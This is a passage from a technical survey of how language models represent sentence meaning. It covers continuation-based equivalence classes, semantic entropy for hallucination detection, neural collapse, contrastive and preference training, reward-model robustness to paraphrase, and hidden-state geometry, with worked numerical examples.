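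The same representation can also capture one-way entailment. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", but not the reverse. Whatever follows from the second sentence also follows from the first, so continuations that suit the second should usually suit the first too. Liu and colleagues therefore take the smaller of the two scores for each continuation, and predict that the sentence whose own scores are closer to these minimums is the one entailed. If two continuations score 0.3 and 0.2 after the first sentence and 0.3 and 0.1 after the second, the minimums are 0.3 and 0.1, which are the second sentence's scores. With LLaMA 13B, this method was right about the direction for about 64 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

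In the 2023 paper, meanings depend on fine-tuning, but these similarities appear without it. All the GPT-2, Falcon and LLaMA models in the table were only pre-trained. Fine-tuning made almost no difference. LLaMA 13B scored 65.3, a version with instruction tuning scored 65.1, and a version trained on human feedback scored 65.9. Neither fine-tuned version was trained on labeled paraphrases, which might help more.

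Soatto and his three co-authors have since changed their position. In their 2024 paper (Liu and colleagues), they attribute two kinds of meaning to language models: classes of complete sentences that share a vector after fine-tuning, and classes of unfinished texts that share continuations after pre-training.

### What else changes a continuation

Grouping texts by their continuations is a poor way to group them by meaning, because much besides meaning affects what comes next. "The bridge is closed, sir" and "Bridge's shut, mate" state the same fact, but a model will probably continue the first politely and the second casually. Punctuation matters too, since the sentence can go on after "The dog ate the bone" but a new one has to start after "The dog ate the bone." When Liu and colleagues did not add missing full stops, Falcon's correlation fell from 65.7 to 60.1.

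They saw a larger mismatch in LLaVA, a model that accepts both images and text. It tended to write a caption when given an image, but when given a caption, it continued the text, often unpredictably. A picture and an accurate description of it therefore have different meanings under the continuation definition.

Grouping texts by their continuations can also put sentences with different meanings in the same class. "The bridge closed at noon." and "The bridge closed at one." can't both be true of the same closure, yet almost anything that could follow one could follow the other. A sample of 20 short continuations may easily contain none that depends on the hour.

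Prompting the model to continue with what a sentence implies reduces some of these problems. When Liu and colleagues added "This sentence implies" to the end of each text, without searching for the best wording, LLaMA 13B's correlation with human judgments rose from 65.3 to 77.8, slightly above SimCSE's. The added words make the model's predictions depend more on what the sentence claims and less on how someone might carry on talking, so the improvement comes partly from the researchers' choice to ask about implication.

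### Semantic entropy

A question narrows the possible continuations further, since an answer to "When did the bridge close?" mostly has to give a time. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used questions to estimate how unsure a model is. A model whose answers vary between "Paris" and "Rome" is unsure of the answer, while "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording. Like Soatto and colleagues a few months later, they define a meaning as an equivalence class of sentences, but they count two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other, given the question (two-way entailment).

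The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question from the model.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If a separate entailment model finds that each of the two follows from the other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ P ln P, where P is a group's total probability.

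The result is called semantic entropy. It is zero when all the answers are in one group and grows as the probability spreads over more groups. Suppose that a model gives these five answers:

| Answer | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "At noon." | 0.30 | noon |
| "It closed at noon." | 0.25 | noon |
| "Midday." | 0.25 | noon |
| "At one o'clock." | 0.15 | one o'clock |
| "It closed at one." | 0.05 | one o'clock |

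Treating every wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.49. The groups have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, so the semantic entropy is −(0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.20 ln 0.20) = 0.50. Most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, we can use each group's share of the sampled answers. Here the shares are three fifths and two fifths, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.67.

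Kuhn and colleagues tested whether high semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. On trivia questions, semantic entropy scored 0.83 for OPT 30B, a pre-trained model without fine-tuning. Out of ten samples, the model gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

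Grouping answers by meaning added little to that score, since an entropy that ignored meaning but corrected for answer length reached 0.80. Grouping added more in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), where models answered in full sentences, which leave more room for rephrasing. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and the ungrouped entropy 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on hidden states to predict correctness scored 0.687.

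### When the groups depend on the order

With a perfect judge, two-way entailment is an equivalence relation. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, and the same holds in reverse. Real judges make mistakes, and when Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs by hand, they found it right about 93 percent of the time on trivia answers, but only 61 percent when they made the sampling so random that many answers were nonsense. They acknowledge that the judged relation isn't strictly transitive, so the groups might depend on the order in which answers are compared, although they saw no noticeable problem in practice. The algorithm compares a new answer only with a group's first member, so it doesn't check for conflicts with the other members.

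Strict entailment has a different drawback. It separates answers that differ only in detail. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a television service was launched, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. The 2024 paper *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* describes a similar failure, where one of two correct descriptions of mammals added "like humans and dogs".

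For statements in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This puts "1998" together with "1 October 1998", but it isn't transitive even with a perfect judge. "1998" also matches "1 November 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998". If each new answer is still compared only with a group's first member, the order decides the outcome:

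| Order of the answers | Groups | Entropy from shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, 1 October, 1 November | all three together | 0 |
| 1 October, 1998, 1 November | 1 October with 1998; 1 November alone | 0.64 |
| 1 November, 1998, 1 October | 1 November with 1998; 1 October alone | 0.64 |

The same three answers can therefore make a model look certain or uncertain.

Later work confirms that the choice of judge matters. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs of short answers that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8 percent of the merges were clearly wrong. On two question sets, entailment grouping was slightly worse at predicting errors than matching the words, with an AUROC 1.1 to 2.6 points lower. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with a person's. Entailment judges and a method that clusters sentence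 vectors did about equally well, scoring between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures where 1 means perfect agreement.

A judge can also be better at recognizing some meanings than others, for instance because one answer is usually short and another long. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, study very weak judges, which call two answers equivalent only slightly more often when they share a meaning than when they don't. More answers can make up for a weaker judge, but only to a point. With three meanings and n answers, the judge's slight advantage can shrink almost as fast as n^(−3/4) if it is the same for every meaning, but the limit is generally n^(−5/8) if it varies. This holds even when the researcher knows exactly how the advantage varies, because the researcher can't tell from a verdict of "same" which meaning the two answers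 share, and so can't correct the verdict.

Some later methods group answers without testing entailment, and others don't use classes. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) clusters sentence vectors, which still depend on an outside model. Kernel Language Entropy, a method that *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes, uses degrees of similarity instead of classes. It puts the similarities in a matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the eigenvalues. For two equally likely answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 when s = 1, as for a single class, and 0.69 when s = 0, as for two classes. When s = 0.5, it is 0.56, which no division of the two answers into classes can produce. With this method, "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as partly the same, and the order in which answers are compared no longer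 matters.

### What the spread of answers leaves out

Even with perfect groups, semantic entropy would not measure truth. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that if a model gives the same wrong answer five times, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues had excluded such cases, aiming to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

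High semantic entropy can also be misleading. A model asked to name a French city might answer "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice", which are all correct but fall into different groups. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* objects that the measure does not distinguish this kind of variety from uncertainty. A model may also give two answers because the question has two readings. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about a question's ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and dataset it tested.

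*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that several error-detection methods lost much of their apparent accuracy when a language model marked the answers. Many earlier tests had marked answers as correct if they shared enough words with a reference answer, which agreed much less well with people's judgments. Semantic entropy held up best of the six methods compared, averaging 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.712 for Mistral 7B, but simple statistics about the length of the answers often did as well or better. Length doesn't show which answers are equivalent, so a good error-detection score is weak evidence that the groups are the right ones.

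### Predicting the spread from one hidden state

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether semantic entropy can be predicted from a single hidden state instead. They computed semantic entropy for many questions in the usual way, labeled each question high or low, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from one hidden state. Its AUROC ranged from 0.7 to 0.95 across models and question sets. It worked almost as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer.

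To check that the probe wasn't relying on an accidental feature of the questions, they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it hadn't been trained with such passages. On unfamiliar question sets, the probes predicted wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by about 8 to 11 points of AUROC for three small models, but they still did worse than sampling.

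The hidden state may even indicate uncertainty that isn't apparent from the answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics question to which the model's sampled answers give the same wrong result. Semantic entropy is low, but the hidden state lies near the direction associated with uncertainty.

None of this shows that the model represents the classes themselves. Outside models, DeBERTa or GPT-3.5, decided which answers were equivalent, and the probe learned only how widely the answers spread over those groups. "What is the capital of France?" and "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" would both get the label "low", though their answers differ in meaning. A probe could predict such labels from a sign that the topic is familiar, or from the form of the question. Kossen and colleagues suspect that this happened with one set of biomedical questions, where it was often enough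 to recognize a yes-or-no question, which allows few different answers. Evidence of a class would have to come from the hidden states after the answers. The states after "At noon." and "Midday.", for example, would need to share something that the state after "At one o'clock." lacks.

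## How training on human judgements creates classes

Soatto and colleagues expect a model to acquire meanings when developers fine-tune it on human judgments. People can put a sentence in a class such as "toxic", mark two sentences as having the same meaning, or choose the better of two replies. Only the second kind of judgment is directly about sameness of meaning.

### Class labels and neural collapse

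When a network learns to sort items into classes, its hidden states for items in the same class can cluster tightly around their average. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found this in the last layer of image classifiers of three designs on seven datasets. It happened when training continued after the network already classified almost every training image correctly. They called it neural collapse, a term that also covers the regular arrangement of the class averages.

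Training still has an effect at that stage because the network can become more certain of the right label. Among hidden states of a given length, one direction gives the label "toxic" the highest probability. This direction is the same for every toxic text, whatever its subject, so training pushes the hidden states of all toxic texts toward it.

Suppose hidden states have one coordinate, with two safe texts at −1.5 and −0.5 and two toxic texts at 0.5 and 1.5. The class averages are −1 and 1. The variance within each class is 0.25 and the variance between the averages is 1, so the ratio is 0.25. After more training, the texts might be at −1.05, −0.95, 0.95 and 1.05, which gives a ratio of 0.0025. Complete collapse would be a ratio of zero, which Papyan and colleagues define as a limit that training approaches.

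Training can therefore keep moving the texts in a class closer together without ever giving any two texts the same vector. If each round of training halved the distance between the vectors of the two safe texts, the distance after 20 rounds would be about a millionth of the original, but not zero. The injectivity theorem holds after any finite number of training steps.

Even image classifiers often stay far from the limit. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts the ratio at about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for the hardest set of photographs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an image classifier's hidden states collapsed for training images but not for new ones. A classifier can label new items correctly without collapse if their hidden states are on the right side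 of the boundary.

Pre-training a language model is also a kind of classification, in which each token is a class containing the contexts it follows. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained 230 small models on children's stories. As the models got larger and trained for longer, the spread within classes shrank relative to the distances between classes. But it can't vanish. More than half of the stories begin with "Once upon a time", and three quarters of those continue with a comma. The model always computes the same hidden state after these words, so that state belongs to the comma's class in some stories and to another token's class in the rest.

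Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured 14 pre-trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79 to 91 percent of the variance in hidden states in 13 of the models, and 69 percent in the other. This share didn't fall consistently as model size increased. Abrahao argues that the spread is information the model needs, not unfinished collapse. For example, if the context determines whether the next word is "noon" or "midnight", the hidden states before the two words must differ for the model to predict the right one. Abrahao proves a lower limit on the spread in the binary case.

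These classes come from the text itself rather than from annotators. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on human labels. One dataset contained comments labeled as toxic or not, and another contained sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. They saw no strong evidence of collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

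Their measurement may have missed some collapse, however. It used 168,960 numbers for each comment, 768 at each of 220 positions, whereas a BERT classifier normally uses only one position. The hidden states at that position could have moved closer together even if those at the other positions did not.

Even complete collapse would only reproduce the annotators' labels, and classes as broad as "toxic" and "safe" aren't groups of paraphrases.

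### Pairs of sentences that should match

Developers can train on paraphrases directly by penalizing the distance between the vectors of two sentences that people have judged equivalent. If f(a) is the vector for sentence a, the simplest such loss is

L = Σ ‖f(a) − f(b)‖²,

where the sum runs over all the judged pairs. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so L is zero only if f gives both sentences in each pair the same vector. If the pairs link A with B and B with C, then f(A) = f(B) and f(B) = f(C), so f(A) = f(C), even if nobody ever compared A with C.

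A loss of zero would therefore merge every chain of linked sentences:

- "The bridge shut at noon."
- "The bridge shut around noon."
- "The bridge shut around lunchtime."
- "The bridge shut around one."

An annotator might accept each sentence in a series as a paraphrase of the one before it but reject the last as a paraphrase of the first. The loss has no term for the first and last sentences as a pair unless someone adds one. Training with this loss turns judgments that aren't transitive into true equivalence classes, but discards some of the distinctions people make.

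Suppose there are two groups of 50 paraphrases, and an annotator wrongly links a sentence in one group to a sentence in the other. A model trained to a loss of zero will merge all 100 sentences into one class. That wrongly equates 2,500 pairs across the two groups, although the annotator judged only one of them.

Mistakes like this are hard to avoid in large datasets. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that another model checked 400 paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 and marked 9 of them (2.25 percent) as possibly invalid. If errors occur independently at that rate, a group of 50 paraphrases has about a 68 percent chance of containing at least one bad one.

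The loss has another flaw, which is that a map sending every sentence to the same vector also makes it zero. Sentence encoders, which are models trained to give each sentence one useful vector, avoid this with contrastive training, which also pushes unmatched sentences apart. A common loss for a sentence a and its partner b is

−ln( exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, c)/τ) ).

Here s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The sum runs over b and a set of other sentences, called negatives, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If τ is 0.05, the similarity between a and b is 0.9, and the only negative has a similarity of 0.5 to a, the loss is about 0.0003. If the negative also had a similarity of 0.9, the loss would be 0.69, and training would push the negative away from a.

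Developers often use the other sentences in the same training batch as negatives, so training sometimes pushes real paraphrases apart. Because s can't exceed 1 or fall below −1, the loss can get very small but never reaches zero. The chain argument therefore describes only what the attraction would do by itself. In a finished encoder, the negatives can hold the two ends of a chain apart and leave the middle sentences between them, which produces degrees of similarity rather than classes.

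The developers' choice of training pairs also affects which sentences the vectors group together. One version of SimCSE, a 2021 encoder built on BERT, is trained to pull the vectors of entailment pairs together and push those of contradictions apart. But entailment only has to hold in one direction. "A poodle is barking" and "A husky is barking" both entail "A dog is barking", so training that only pulled pairs together would merge the poodle and husky sentences.

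Many current encoders start from large language models and also train on questions paired with passages that answer them. "When did the bridge close?" and "Why did the bridge close?" might both be paired with "The bridge closed at noon because of the storm." The pairs would then link the two questions through a shared answer. That is useful for a search engine, which should return the same passage for both, but two questions can share a relevant passage without having the same meaning.

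### What a preference says about meaning

In preference training, people choose between two replies to the same prompt. Developers commonly use the choices to train a reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model that gives each reply a score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))),

where r(x, A) is the reward for reply A to prompt x. If the rewards are 2 and 1, people should choose A about 73 percent of the time. If the rewards are equal, they should choose each reply half the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

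Responses that get equal reward form equivalence classes, but these classes don't correspond to meanings. Suppose a bridge closed at noon and someone asks when it closed. "At two o'clock" and "At three o'clock" might get the same low reward because both are wrong, although they contradict each other. "At noon" and "Noon, obviously" give the same time, but the second should get a lower reward because it is rude.

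A reward model also sometimes needs to detect differences in style. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models, includes a terse, formal definition of armed robbery and a casual, wordy one. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop. A good reward model should rank the definitions differently for the two prompts.

Comparing rewards across prompts is even less informative. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry training determines the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant. Suppose the replies to one prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, and the replies to another have 5 and 4. Subtracting 3 from both rewards for the second prompt makes them match the first prompt's rewards without changing any predicted preference. Whether replies to different prompts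 have equal rewards is therefore partly arbitrary.

### The experiments in the 2023 paper

Soatto and colleagues used human preferences to test whether pre-trained models lack meanings and fine-tuned ones have them. They took six datasets in which people had favored one of two replies. Helpful and Harmless come from Anthropic, WebGPT contains answers to questions, and the other three come from Reddit forums. They put two labeled examples in the prompt, asked the model to choose the better reply to a new item, and repeated this with 20 different choices of examples.

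The table shows the percentage of correct choices made by LLaMA 7B, which was only pre-trained, and Alpaca 7B, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. The "constant answer" column shows the best score achievable by always choosing the same option, and the last column shows the scores of reward models trained on 10,000 to over 100,000 examples.

| Dataset | Constant answer | LLaMA 7B | Alpaca 7B | Reward model |
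|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 50.3 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 71.4 |
| Harmless | 51.7 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| WebGPT | 57.3 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 76.7 |
| Ask Physics | 53.5 | 57.5 | 61.4 | 78.1 |
| Ask Engineers | 53.0 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| Explain Like I'm Five | 53.8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 71.5 |

LLaMA, a pre-trained model, beat the constant answer by almost 11 points on Helpful and by about 4 points on average across the six datasets. Alpaca did better than LLaMA on five datasets and worse on Helpful, for an average gain of 2 points. This looks like a small improvement in something LLaMA could already do to some extent, which seems to conflict with Soatto and colleagues' conclusion that pre-trained models can't capture meanings.

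Alpaca's fine-tuning also used instructions with example responses, not these preference labels. The comparison therefore doesn't test the paper's central idea, that fine-tuning builds the annotators' own classes into the model. Soatto and colleagues say a full experiment of that kind was beyond their paper's scope.

Their results were more mixed with a larger model, a version of GPT-3 that they describe as fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. It scored 75.0 on Helpful, almost as high as the reward model's 75.5 on the same sample, but its 51.1 on Explain Like I'm Five was lower than it would have scored by always giving the same answer. On Harmless, its score rose from 60.5 with 2 examples in the prompt to 64.5 with 16. The model's parameters didn't change, so the extra examples must have helped it apply abilities it already had. Scores also varied widely with the choice of examples,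 for both pre-trained and fine-tuned models. A low score may therefore mean that the model didn't work out the task from the prompt, even if it could distinguish the replies.

A more basic problem is that preference accuracy doesn't measure whether the model treats paraphrases of the same reply alike. The model's answer sorts whole comparisons into two classes, those where reply A is better and those where reply B is better. Swapping the two replies changes the correct answer, although neither reply's meaning has changed.

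A model could pick the reply that annotators prefer by relying on something unrelated to meaning, such as length. It could also understand both replies perfectly and pick the other one because its standards differ from the annotators'. High accuracy shows that a model can predict human choices, which often requires some understanding of the replies, but it isn't evidence that the model represents meanings as equivalence classes of sentences.

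### When people disagree

The preference labels also don't show how much voters disagreed. Soatto and colleagues computed the entropy of the votes for the two replies in four Reddit forums, including three they had used in the experiments. Entropy is 0 bits if all the votes go to one reply and 1 bit if they split evenly. The averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 bits. A 77–23 split has an entropy of about 0.78 bits, and a 72–28 split has about 0.86.

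Votes don't measure disagreement exactly, because Reddit users can vote for both replies or see only one. Still, a label that records only the winner is the same for a narrow lead and a unanimous vote. Soatto and colleagues warn that inconsistent labels can't support a consistent system of meanings. The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for disagreement better because it predicts a probability, but it is the probability that people prefer one reply to another, not that they consider the two equivalent.

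*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) examines the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on the Anthropic data after randomly swapping some of the preferred and rejected replies. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the average difference between the rewards for the two replies in one model, while a larger model required 33 percent.

With half of the labels swapped, the labels contain no information about which reply people preferred. Yet the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model trained on noise can therefore group replies in a systematic way that has nothing to do with human judgment.

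### Reward models under rewording

A reward model can reasonably give paraphrases different scores, since one wording may be clearer or more polite. But if someone rewords two replies without changing which is better, the model should still score the same one higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of replies if some edit keeps their content and the human ranking but reverses the model's ranking.

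*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models of the time in this way, applying 28 kinds of change to pairs from a standard benchmark. One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred reply is "Dolphin and shark", while the other names three animals. Llama 3 70B rewrote the prompt and both replies, turning the preferred one into "Shark and dolphin".

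Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model from 91 to 75 percent, so it must have reversed the model's ranking of at least 16 percent of the pairs. Accuracy fell from 88 to 80 percent for a 20-billion-parameter model and from 92 to 82 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of the paraphrases by hand, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning enough to justify a reversal.

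That explanation doesn't work for another of their tests, which replaced ordinary letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. This reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 90 to 59 percent. The two versions look the same to a person, but the model receives different tokens.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. For a reply y with a human score s and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimized

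(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term fits the human score, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of the two wordings. They set α to 10. For comparison, they trained another model without the penalty, adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the same human scores as the originals. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the replies were paraphrased.

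| Kind of prompt | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty for different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

The penalty helped a lot with ordinary chat and safety, but barely or not at all with the other two. It also made the model more robust to changes it hadn't been trained on, such as typing errors, but accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell by 2 to 6 points. Wu and colleagues then used the models to select the best of 64 replies, or to choose replies for further training. Another language model rated the results from the model trained with the penalty as better in up to 59 percent of comparisons.

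Penalising differences in reward between paraphrases is about as direct a way as any to teach a model that they belong together, but it doesn't require their hidden states to be similar. The penalty is zero whenever the reward ignores the coordinates that record wording. Training can therefore create equivalence classes in the readout while the hidden states still differ with the wording.

The tests need good paraphrases, which aren't always available. *Poolwise* (2026), which measures how stable reward scores are when prompts change, left 50 of its 519 prompts out of the paraphrase test. For these prompts, automatic rewriting twice returned either the original or a version shorter than five words.

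### One model before and after instruction tuning

The best way to find out what fine-tuning adds is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, using paraphrases instead of preferences, but such comparisons are rare. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, compared LLaMA 7B with ten versions fine-tuned on different sets of instructions. One set was the Alpaca data, which allows a comparison with the 2023 experiments.

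They took the last token's hidden state in the final layer and computed the average cosine similarity between pairs of paraphrases, minus the average between pairs that weren't paraphrases. A larger gap means the model separates the two kinds of pairs more clearly. They also measured how often a model gave the same answer when they reworded a factual query, for example from "X was born in" to "X is originally from".

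| Measure | LLaMA 7B | Alpaca version | Range of all ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, with similar sentences as non-paraphrases | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.014 to 0.045 |
| Gap, with random sentences as non-paraphrases | 0.140 | 0.226 | 0.108 to 0.308 |
| Gap for factual queries | 0.474 | 0.591 | 0.513 to 0.629 |
| Same answer to reworded factual queries | 81.9% | 84.5% | 80.5% to 84.8% |

Instruction tuning usually widened the gap between paraphrases and non-paraphrases, although one version had a smaller gap than LLaMA on the set with random sentences. All the gaps are small when the non-paraphrases are similar sentences with a different meaning, so much of the larger gap on the other sets may come from paraphrases sharing a topic or words. Seven of the ten versions also gave slightly more consistent answers than LLaMA, while the other three were about as consistent or less so.

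The Alpaca version improved on all four measures, even though Alpaca scored lower than LLaMA on the Helpful preferences in the 2023 experiments. Consistency across paraphrases can therefore rise from one model to another while preference accuracy falls.

Fierro and colleagues also looked for the cause of the improvement. After tuning, the hidden state at the end of the name of a person or thing contained more information related to that person or thing, which could help the model find the right answer however someone words the query. They found no evidence that the tuned models represented the relation itself better, for example what "was born in" and "is originally from" have in common. The tuned models may therefore have become more consistent without forming better classes of paraphrases. Part of the improvement could also come from the prompts, which were different for LLaMA and the tuned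 versions.

The comparison by sampled continuations showed almost no effect of instruction tuning or human feedback on LLaMA 13B. Tuned models also remain sensitive to wording. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that rephrasing a task's instructions changed the relative performance of the models it tested, which included a version of Alpaca.

More targeted training may do better. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) describes fine-tuning two Llama models on consistent answers that GPT-4 gave to paraphrased questions. Both models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much they had learned about paraphrases from pre-training and how much from the earlier tuning.

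## Where paraphrases and translations lie inside real models

The two bridge sentences almost surely have different hidden states in any real model. Meanings could still form a linear quotient if rewording always moved sentences along the same nuisance directions and changing their meaning never did. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested parts of this idea on openly available models by comparing the hidden states of paraphrases with those of sentences with different meanings.

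### Why distance is a poor guide

Testing whether paraphrases are close together can easily mislead, because hidden states can represent wording as well as meaning. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents meaning and the other two represent wording. Two paraphrases might be at (3, 10, 0) and (3, 0, 10), and a sentence with the opposite meaning at (−3, 10, 0). The cosine similarity is only 0.08 between the paraphrases, but 0.83 between the first paraphrase and the sentence with the opposite meaning. A readout that uses only the first coordinate would still group the paraphrases together and separate them from the third sentence.

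*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared different vectors for the same sentence in four models from the BERT family, including the average of the sentence's token vectors and the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In ELECTRA and DeBERTa, these two vectors were almost perpendicular, yet simple classifiers did about equally well with either on tests of grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together, but the classifiers' results differed a lot depending on which one they used.

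They also trained a small network to recognize a sentence's phrase structure from one kind of ELECTRA vector, and it worked on the other kind too. Both kinds therefore stored this information in the same way, although the cosine similarity between them was near zero. The experiment did not include paraphrases or models that generate text, but it shows that low cosine similarity is weak evidence of different content.

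In larger models, a paraphrase can even lie farther from the original sentence than a sentence with a different meaning does. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) used 1,400 groups of sentences, each containing an anchor sentence and, on average, 24 paraphrases of it and 21 sentences with a changed meaning. One anchor is a question about how battery storage is characterized in renewable energy. A paraphrase of it begins "What's the deal with battery storage", and a sentence with a changed meaning replaces "battery" with "capacitor".

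They measured how far each sentence moved the hidden state from the anchor's along 256 random directions. For each sentence whose meaning had been changed, they divided the squared movement by the average squared movement of the paraphrases in its group. The average ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86 in the seven models. Random directions sample the whole space fairly evenly, so a ratio below 1 means that rewording typically moved the hidden state farther than changing the meaning did. This isn't surprising, since the paraphrases often rewrite the whole sentence while many of the meaning changes affect only a word or two. But sorting these sentences by distance would often group sentences with different meanings.

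### Searching for directions that ignore wording

Researchers can instead look for directions along which a sentence's representation moves a lot when its meaning changes and only a little when it is reworded. Dasgupta and colleagues did this in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat. They used 57,400 sentences in 1,400 groups, each with an anchor sentence, 20 paraphrases of it, 10 related sentences with a different meaning and 10 unrelated ones. For the anchor "What is the official language of France?", a related sentence asks about the national currency, and an unrelated one asks about the longest river in South America.

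They used half of each group to find the directions and kept the other half for testing. Let Δ be the hidden state of a sentence minus the hidden state of its anchor. Averaging the matrices ΔΔᵀ over the paraphrases gives a matrix P, and averaging them over the sentences with other meanings gives a matrix C. For a direction v, vᵀPv is the average squared movement that rewording causes along v, and vᵀCv is the same for changes of meaning. The best directions are those with the largest ratio

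λ = vᵀCv / vᵀPv,

which are solutions of the generalized eigenvalue equation Cv = λPv.

Suppose rewording moves the hidden state by 0.1 along one direction and a change of meaning moves it by 2. The ratio of the squared movements is 4/0.01 = 400. Along another direction, the movements might be 1 and 1.5, for a ratio of 2.25. The first direction ranks higher under this method, even though the hidden state may vary more in other directions overall.

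With only ten paraphrases and about 4,000 coordinates, P is zero in almost every direction, so Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to P to avoid dividing by zero. A direction can then get a high ratio just because the ten paraphrases happened not to vary along it, which makes the test on the other half of the group essential.

The test of the directions measured how much of the difference between two groups' average hidden states fell outside the chosen 32-dimensional subspace. Only 1 to 2 percent of the difference's squared length did, whereas a random subspace of that size would leave more than 99 percent outside. This looks like strong evidence that meaning occupies a small part of the hidden state.

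The reported numbers, however, are hard to reconcile with the method. If the subspace comes from one group, the matrix C averages over only ten sentences, so at most ten of the 32 directions can have a ratio above zero, and the other 22 are arbitrary. The comparison with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of greatest overall variation, is even harder to explain. The half of a group used for fitting has 21 sentences, counting the anchor, so 20 directions can contain every difference among them. Thirty-two principal components would therefore contain every informative direction the contrastive method can find, and PCA should do at least as well on this test. But at layer 8 of a Llama model, the reported share outside the subspace is 0.8 percent for the contrastive method and 52 percent for PCA.

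Dasgupta and colleagues may have pooled sentences from several groups when they fitted the subspaces, which would remove the contradiction. But they describe each group as having its own subspace and present the result as local structure rather than a single projection that works for all sentences. If every group needs different directions, one linear map can't recover the meanings of all sentences.

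### Whether the same directions work for new sentences

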